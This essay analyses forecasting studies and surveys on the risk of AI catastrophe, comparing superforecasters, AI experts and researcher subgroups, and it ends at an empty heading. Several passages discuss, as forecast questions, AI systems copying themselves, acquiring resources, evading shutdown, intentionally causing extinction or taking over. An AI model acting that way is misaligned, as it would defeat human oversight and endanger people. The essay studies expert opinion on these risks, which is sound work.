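Take a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They give a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 28% if it did. If it didn't, their estimate should fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65 = 15.7%. They therefore have a 35% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3 points, for an average movement of

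0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 points.

Under this method, an event scores low if it would greatly change someone's view but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would hardly change their view.

Percentage points are a poor measure for skeptics, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but adds only a tenth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured the movement from an old estimate q to a new estimate p on a logarithmic scale:

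movement = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

They averaged this over the two possible results and compared the average with the maximum, which is what a person would learn by finding out whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The question in the example is worth about 2% of that maximum.

The organizers compared the gap between two people's estimates before and after an event to see whether it would bring the estimates closer together. The strongest crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The typical pair on this question was a skeptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

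| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | – |

Averaging the odds that Blake and Yael gave to the finding gives a combined probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. This was one of the largest reductions for a typical pair, but the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between another skeptic and another concerned participant.

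Blake's and Yael's estimates would move further apart if testers found the dangerous abilities. They would move closer together only if 2030 passed without such a finding, because Yael's estimate would then fall. The same was broadly true of the two groups. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

Skeptics could hardly have expected large increases in their estimates. A person whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The organizers also didn't ask what participants would think if several events all happened, so nobody knows how much of the gap the indicators could explain together.

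| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned estimate if yes / no | Skeptics' estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
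| Major powers officially at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each figure in this table is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants and found that the ranking of most questions is largely noise, because each group had only 11 people.

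Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics cared about superforecasters' views and ignored those of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want. One skeptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If so, the groups disagree about whose judgment is a good guide to the evidence.

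Most of these questions won't be resolved until 2030, and some of the answers would do little to settle the dispute. The mathematical list included the unsolved problems that David Hilbert set in 1900 and the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics put the probability that AI would solve one of them twice as high as the concerned group did, but neither group expected a solution to change their estimates of catastrophe much.

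People may disagree about whether the event in the METR question has happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that evading shutdown could mean that copies of a system automatically replace one another, or that the system can break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. A concerned participant and a skeptic could each conclude from the same test that they had been right.

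### Different starting points

The groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of disasters, but the groups expected those disasters at different times. Rosenberg and colleagues defined the disasters as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Any of these outcomes | Concerned group | Skeptics |
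|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The groups' final median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Widening the set of disasters reduces this factor to 4.6, and then extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3, so by this measure the wider set produces most of the agreement. In percentage points, however, the wider set increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10.

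The two groups also disagreed about which disasters were more likely. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that severely reduced well-being, for example by creating a surveillance state.

The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best outcomes. Its median forecast was a 38% chance that by 2100 people will widely use powerful AI and typical well-being will be above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% among the skeptics. The skeptics gave more weight to a middling world, and they gave a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The groups differ here in how much they expect AI to change the world, for better or worse.

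Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting assumptions. Skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, that new technologies take longer to develop and spread than their inventors expect, and that people respond to dangers along the way. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Skeptics found it extraordinary to claim that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought this of the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines more intelligent than themselves.

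Skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, such as people building a superintelligent system, the system acquiring harmful goals, and safeguards failing. Some concerned participants instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. The two approaches can give very different estimates. With five independent conditions, each 60% likely to be met, the probability of catastrophe is 8% (0.6⁵) if all five are needed to cause it and 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) if all five are needed to avoid it.

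A person with a complete list of possibilities would get the same answer either way. Real lists are incomplete, and people are tempted to count whatever is missing toward the outcome they expect by default, which is survival for skeptics and disaster for the concerned group.

The two groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics argued that only a small share of all possible goals would require killing everyone, and that violence and deception have downsides even for a machine. Blake compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but have never tried to wipe out. Concerned participants replied with the argument from instrumental convergence, which is that an AI could use the Earth's resources for almost any goal, so people might die as a side effect or because they were in the way. The skeptics understood this argument, and some thought it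 plausible, but they wanted to see it demonstrated in real systems before giving it much weight.

### Explanations or restatements?

Some of these beliefs are so close to the estimates that they explain very little. Someone who thinks people can always switch off a dangerous AI has already judged one major kind of catastrophe unlikely. Several of the differences Rosenberg and colleagues identified are steps in calculating the estimate, such as how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction and how hard it would be to kill everyone. These differences show which steps people disagree about, but don't explain why they disagree.

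In the project, the belief that divided concerned participants from skeptics most cleanly was about economic growth. Concerned participants gave between 15% and 75% for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while no skeptic gave more than 11.2%. If this disagreement explained the gap in their estimates of catastrophe, the gap should narrow when both groups assume such growth. But under that assumption, the concerned group's median estimate was 26% and the skeptics' was 0.5%. Ten participants thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no difference. Some of the eight argued that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control powerful AI.

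The METR question narrows the gap somewhat more. If both groups assume that testers find the dangerous abilities, the ratio between their medians falls substantially, from 250 to 25, although skeptics would still give only a 1% chance of catastrophe.

The most general difference was that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with many steps and the skeptics didn't. This looks more like an explanation, because it isn't about AI. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that it only counts as a difference in worldview if concerned people reason the same way about other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be defending a conclusion they already hold. Another reader suggested that concerned people have to argue this way because anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory of why it will come, while skeptics can point out that nothing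 like an AI catastrophe has ever happened.

Asking the same people about unrelated forecasts could test both objections, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this for future research. Someone in the same discussion replied to the second reader that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, no matter why people make them. That may be a good reason to give a low estimate, but it doesn't show that a general distrust of such arguments led the skeptics to theirs.

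Participants may also not have known what their own estimates depended on. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of catastrophe to 37% if AI caused two large and escalating disasters by 2030. When participants had an hour for the question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several then lowered theirs because governments had begun to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that views on AI risk may rest partly on worldviews that people find hard to put into words. If so, the reasons participants gave in the debate may only partly explain their estimates.

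## Do AI specialists give higher estimates than forecasters and other experts?

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants on both sides of the 2023 debate for their opinions, so the debate can't show what a typical specialist or forecaster thinks. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better guide, because its organizers recruited people for their expertise or forecasting record.

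### The tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Ezra Karger, who led the study, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, with experts from all fields working together. In the third stage, superforecasters and experts joined the same teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

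All participants estimated the risk that AI would cause extinction or a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction meant wiping out humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, and a catastrophe meant killing more than 10% of people within five years. Participants also answered a random selection of questions about nearer events, such as AI's scores on particular tests.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best earned the highest scores. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations.

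Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
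| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

In the full 2023 report on the tournament, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median 2% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the 15 people who studied existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75%.

With groups this small, a different draw of participants could have produced somewhat different medians. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that the top of the 95% confidence interval for extinction from any cause was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for experts in particular fields, and five times for general existential-risk experts. If the intervals for AI extinction had the same ratios, they would run from roughly 0.27 to 0.54% for superforecasters, 1.7 to 5.2% for AI experts, 1.2 to 3.5% for nuclear and biological experts,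 and 2.1 to 10.6% for general existential-risk experts. The true intervals are probably wider, especially for the 29 AI experts. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, but it could easily explain the differences among the three groups of experts.

### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates varied far more within each group than between groups. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero. Most AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two gave much lower ones. Grilo (2024) found that seven of 163 participants put the risk at exactly zero (*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

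The eightfold difference between the two medians is small compared with this spread. Many superforecasters were more worried than many AI experts, so a person's group doesn't predict their estimate well. Some of the spread matters little in practice, though. A government would probably treat a risk of one in a billion much like a risk of one in a million, and half the superforecasters gave answers between zero and 0.38%, so they differ by at most 0.38 percentage points. The AI experts disagree more in percentage points, because their answers cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

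The two groups' estimates are also closer for later deadlines. AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, but for extinction by 2100 it was only eight times as high. So part of their disagreement seems to be about when AI might become dangerous, as with the skeptics and the concerned group in 2023.

### Do the specialists simply know more?

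The nuclear and biological experts' median was 2%, much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. On a ratio scale, the gap between the AI experts and these other experts is only about a fifth of the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. If AI experts gave higher estimates because they knew more about AI, the other experts should have answered more like superforecasters, since neither group specialized in AI. Educated members of the public also gave a median of 2%. Their answers deserve less weight, since the public's estimates of extinction fell so far when the format changed, but they make the superforecasters look like the unusual group.

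The nuclear and biological experts may have drawn on some of the AI experts' knowledge. They shared teams with AI experts from the second stage on, and the organizers had given everyone background material that included earlier expert estimates.

Superforecasters could have learned from the experts too once the teams were mixed, but hardly any changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the experts had nothing to teach them. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because written comments seemed a poor way to settle such complicated questions. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so fewer experts were left to persuade them.

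Karger and colleagues' less charitable explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result could soon prove them wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

### Did worried people become experts?

The tournament collected no data on why experts had entered their fields, so it can't show directly whether their worry came before their expertise. The general existential-risk experts gave the highest median estimate, which is consistent with either order.

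The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. This could help explain why the nuclear and biological experts were so worried about a technology outside their field.

But the tournament's AI experts don't seem unusually worried for their profession. Their median was 3% for extinction by 2100, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5% to a broader set of outcomes. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris, and added that recruitment may have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told Karger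 they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real.

Nuclear experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters, putting the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.55%, compared with 0.074%. The ratio is just over seven, almost the same as for AI, so the gap probably isn't caused by something specific to AI.

Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural events, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. If the experts had exaggerated every danger, or had been careless with very small probabilities, their figure here should also have been higher than the superforecasters'. Karger points out that natural events have a long historical record from which anyone can estimate a rate. AI and nuclear extinction have no such record, so participants had to choose their own starting point.

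### Do forecasters rely too much on the past?

Good forecasters of elections or oil prices usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. This works well when the future resembles the past, but it could fail for a technology with no close precedent.

The forecasts of economic growth suggest that superforecasters did rely on the past. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. The world economy has never grown that fast, so a forecast based on its history will be low.

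AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined with a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their median dates for AI writing three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. Superforecasters evidently accepted that AI would do things no machine had done before, but they were more doubtful that such systems would transform the economy or kill large numbers of people.

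Participants who saw little risk expected regulation to work and people to avoid handing control to dangerous systems. They also gave practical reasons to doubt that AI would cause extinction. For example, millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down.

That objection applies to extinction but hardly at all to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, so comparing the median estimates for the two outcomes shows roughly how much it mattered. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. The two groups therefore had fairly similar views on how likely a catastrophe was to become an extinction. On a logarithmic scale, more than four-fifths of the gap between their extinction estimates was already present in their catastrophe estimates.

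Different expectations about AGI could explain some of this. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar presents this as evidence that superforecasters' estimates depend on AGI timelines.

But the question in the follow-up was only about the probability of "human extinction", whatever the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had given a median of 1% for extinction from any cause, and experts from all fields had given 6%. The higher answers may therefore come mostly from the wording rather than the assumption about AGI. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts, which again suggests that the groups differ less about the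 long run.

### Do forecasters have the better record?

Superforecasters earned their title mostly by forecasting geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Their record shows that they are good at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, but it includes no questions like whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, was meant to substitute for scoring against outcomes. In both groups, the best scorers had lower medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

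It is unclear whether skill at predicting other people's answers carries over to predicting the future. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Both groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may come mostly from knowing one another.

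Some forecasters with excellent records give higher estimates than the typical superforecaster. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed to Samotsvety and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, which both did well in a forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander. Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%. Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover, which covers more outcomes than extinction, at 25%. As the commenter said, these are only a few cases, and ties between the forecasting and AI safety communities make them hard to interpret.

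### Who was right about the short-term questions?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
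| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress was faster than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were further off. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. This calculation assumes the results were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are closer to 2.5 to 1.

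The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were more than 30 times too high. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, but both groups of experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have forecast better partly because specialists are generally optimistic about the technology they study.

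Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but the typical participant did worse than two simple formulas, one based on no change and the other on the existing trend continuing.

The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were also all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected this before the scoring, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made very similar short-term forecasts. A person can correctly predict that AI will pass a mathematics test and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it, which also depends on the system's goals and on how companies and governments respond.

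Waiting longer won't help much in showing which estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose somebody thinks the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right, and humanity then reaches 2100 without an extinction from AI. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%, so the odds would move in the superforecasters' favor by a factor of only 1.027. That person's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 50% to 50.7%.

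The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. The answer will be further evidence of which group understands AI progress better, but little evidence of which is right about extinction.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The institute's newer panel of experts, superforecasters and the public began answering questions in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. After three months of surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between superforecasters and experts, and no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. But these early surveys were mostly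 about how quickly AI would advance and spread, and the largest disagreements have been about other questions.

By 2026, superforecasters expected AI to advance slightly faster than experts did.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI (asked in 2022) | 2046 | 2060 | – |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (asked in spring 2026) | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (spring 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
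| AI forecasts better than superforecasters (early 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The questions and participants have changed since 2022, so the dates in the first two rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the superforecasters' date went from 14 years later than the experts' to three years earlier, which is hard to explain by wording alone. Good Judgment, the company that organizes many of the superforecasters' projects, disputes one of the institute's descriptions of this change. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that superforecasters are the most "bullish" group on AI's ability to forecast.

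Superforecasters now also expect serious harm from AI. In a survey run in May and June 2026, they gave a median 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The experts' median was 62%, and the public's was 35%.

The same survey used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Respondents estimated the risk from AI under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

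| AI catastrophe, experts' median | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts' estimate for 2100 is 10%, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular rate of progress. Assuming slow progress, their estimate is 2%, about the same as the superforecasters' in 2022. The new panel also includes economists and policy researchers, so the lower estimates don't necessarily mean that AI experts have become less worried.

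The institute's published highlights give no median for superforecasters on this question, so it is unclear whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on catastrophe, as they have on AI progress. Their 70% estimate for a major harmful event doesn't settle this, since an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than one that kills 800 million. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill so many people. Someone who reasons this way can expect an AI disaster by 2050 and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

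## Among AI researchers, do subfield, seniority, citations and employer matter?

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts disagreed with one another far more than they disagreed, as a group, with superforecasters. The term "AI expert" covers a professor who has worked on logic and planning since the 1990s, a doctoral student who trains image models, and an engineer at a frontier company, one of the few that build the most advanced systems. These people know different things about AI and have different stakes in it, so their estimates might differ in predictable ways.

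In the large surveys, these factors mostly don't matter. Citations and whether someone works at a university or a company don't make much difference, and seniority makes only a little. The big differences by employer appear among people who work on AI safety, where the samples are tiny. For frontier companies, there are many public statements but very few numbers.

### Seniority and citations

AI Impacts used its 2023 survey to examine whether the most accomplished researchers take AI catastrophe less seriously, as would be expected if it were mainly a newcomer's worry. It counted how many people in each group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is built.

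| Respondents | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 20 or more years in the field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers answered almost exactly like everyone else. Those with 10,000 citations differed by 1.5 points, a gap that would reach twice its standard error only if the group had about 4,400 members, and the whole survey had 2,778 respondents. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's much older survey gave a mean of 8%, close to the 2023 sample's 9%, although the questions differed.

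People with 20 or more years in the field do stand out, differing from the whole sample by almost ten points. Whether chance could explain that gap depends on the size of the group. With 100 people, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so chance could just about explain it. With 200, the margin would be about seven points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The groups also overlap. Everyone with 10,000 citations is also in the 1,000-citation group, and many of them must have long careers too. The top row includes everybody, so comparing the 20-year group with it understates how far they differ from everyone else. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the share among the other nine-tenths would be 58.9%, and the gap between the two would be about 11 points.

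Grace and colleagues nonetheless conclude that seniority had little effect on answers to this question. The table is consistent with that, because a small shift in answers can produce a large change in the share above a cutoff. Fewer than half the veterans gave 5% or more, so their median is below 5%, while the median for the full sample is exactly 5%. But people tend to answer in round numbers. If one veteran in ten said 2% where a younger colleague would have said 5%, that three-point difference would account for the whole gap in the table.

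The decline may reflect when researchers entered the field and who stayed, rather than researchers becoming calmer as they gain experience. Somebody with 20 years in the field in 2023 started by 2003, when few people expected neural networks to achieve much. They have seen many bold predictions about AI fail, and may have learned a lesson from that, sound or outdated. People who joined after 2015 may have chosen the field because they already expected AI to become very powerful. Some worried veterans may also have left for policy work and stopped publishing at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its sample.

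AI Impacts could partly separate these explanations by comparing the 2016 and 2023 survey answers of researchers who started before 2003. The 2023 group should give lower estimates than the 2016 group if experience lowers them, and about the same estimates if the generation matters. The comparison would be rough because the 2016 survey had only 352 respondents.

### Subfield

In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists, who study how computers process language. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, while the rest disagreed.

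The linguists had to decide for themselves how probable something must be to count as "plausible", so their 36% can't be compared directly with the 58% of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the linguists took "plausible" to mean at least 10%, the right comparison is with the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 10% chance. That share was 38% in 2023, close to the linguists' 36%, but 48% in the 2022 edition of the same survey.

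The surveys also asked about different events. Many people would survive a nuclear war, so the linguists were considering a milder disaster than extinction, which should have made them more likely to agree. But their question covered only the period to the end of the century, while the AI Impacts question has no deadline. About 5% of the 6,323 linguists in the target group took part, compared with 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023.

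In the other survey, from 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, to divide 100% probability among the same kinds of outcome that AI Impacts uses. The median response was 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one.

AI Impacts drew its 2016 and 2022 samples from the same two conferences, and both times the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. All three surveys covered the same subfield, so subfield can't explain the difference between 2% and 5%. Opinion may have dipped and recovered, or different people may have chosen to reply. When people answer in round numbers, a few of them moving from 5% to 2% can also be enough to shift the median by that much. If surveys of one community can differ this much, a three-point gap between two communities surveyed in different years with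 different questions means very little.

A 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling company, is even harder to interpret. Asked where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. But optimists often worry about catastrophe too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 48% of the people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

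A breakdown by specialty within a single survey would settle the matter. The closest substitute is a comparison of venues. NeurIPS and ICML mostly publish machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI also cover older branches of AI such as planning and logical reasoning. Grace and colleagues report that researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the 2023 sample and that their opinions closely matched those of the full sample, so the other 42% can't have differed much. However, conferences are a crude guide to specialty because many people publish at several of them.

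AI Impacts also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. Its researchers used the answers to study the pace of progress, but nobody appears to have published catastrophe estimates broken down by area.

### Universities and companies

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academic and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The two groups were also close in Field's smaller survey, though industry respondents were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. People in industry were somewhat less likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, but nothing in the results suggests that this hid a large difference.

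"Industry" is a broad category that includes people who build fraud detection for banks or vision systems for cars, and whose employers aren't trying to build AGI. If one industry respondent in twenty worked at a frontier company and all of those respondents answered 50%, the industry median would hardly change. Equal medians are therefore evidence that working for a company doesn't, in general, go with a higher or lower estimate, but they are almost no evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

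A larger survey seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. In summer 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government, "What worries you most about AI?" According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers differed greatly from the familiar picture of computer scientists fixated on a distant existential threat.

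But people can reasonably worry most about something other than the worst outcome they think possible. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its 2023 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the sample these respondents belonged to, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5%.

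### Safety researchers in 2021

Employer mattered a great deal in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He wrote to people who studied long-term questions about AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centers, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people replied.

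One question asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This is broader than extinction, since it would include a future in which people survive but lose most of what they might have achieved. At least one reader was unsure how large a loss counted as drastic.

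| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 40.1% | 30% |
| 5 who worked at MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| 22 who named another employer | 27.8% | 26% |
| OpenAI staff among those 22 | 20.7% | 26% |
| 17 who named no employer | 44.6% | 35% |

The average estimate at MIRI was 80%, nearly four times the average at OpenAI. One reader had predicted before seeing the results that MIRI's estimates would be much higher. Only five people at MIRI responded, too few to give a reliable average, but five people who thought like the other 22 respondents would be very unlikely to average 80% by chance.

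Excluding them lowers the mean from 40% to 35%, less than one might expect. The lower figure is still far above the mean of 23% (median 10%) that 75 AI safety and strategy researchers gave in another team's survey at about the same time. The second survey should have produced higher estimates, because it also counted catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

Bensinger and others proposed several reasons for the difference. The second team had written to more policy groups and had left out OpenAI and DeepMind, and only one of its 43 respondents who named an employer was from MIRI. It also had respondents choose from a list of answers, with fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal. Respondents to the first survey knew that it came from Bensinger, who was known to be pessimistic, and some may have moved their answers toward his view.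 Both surveys predate ChatGPT and cover people who were already working on AI risk. An OpenAI engineer who worked on making models faster, for example, wouldn't have received the first survey.

### The July 2026 statement

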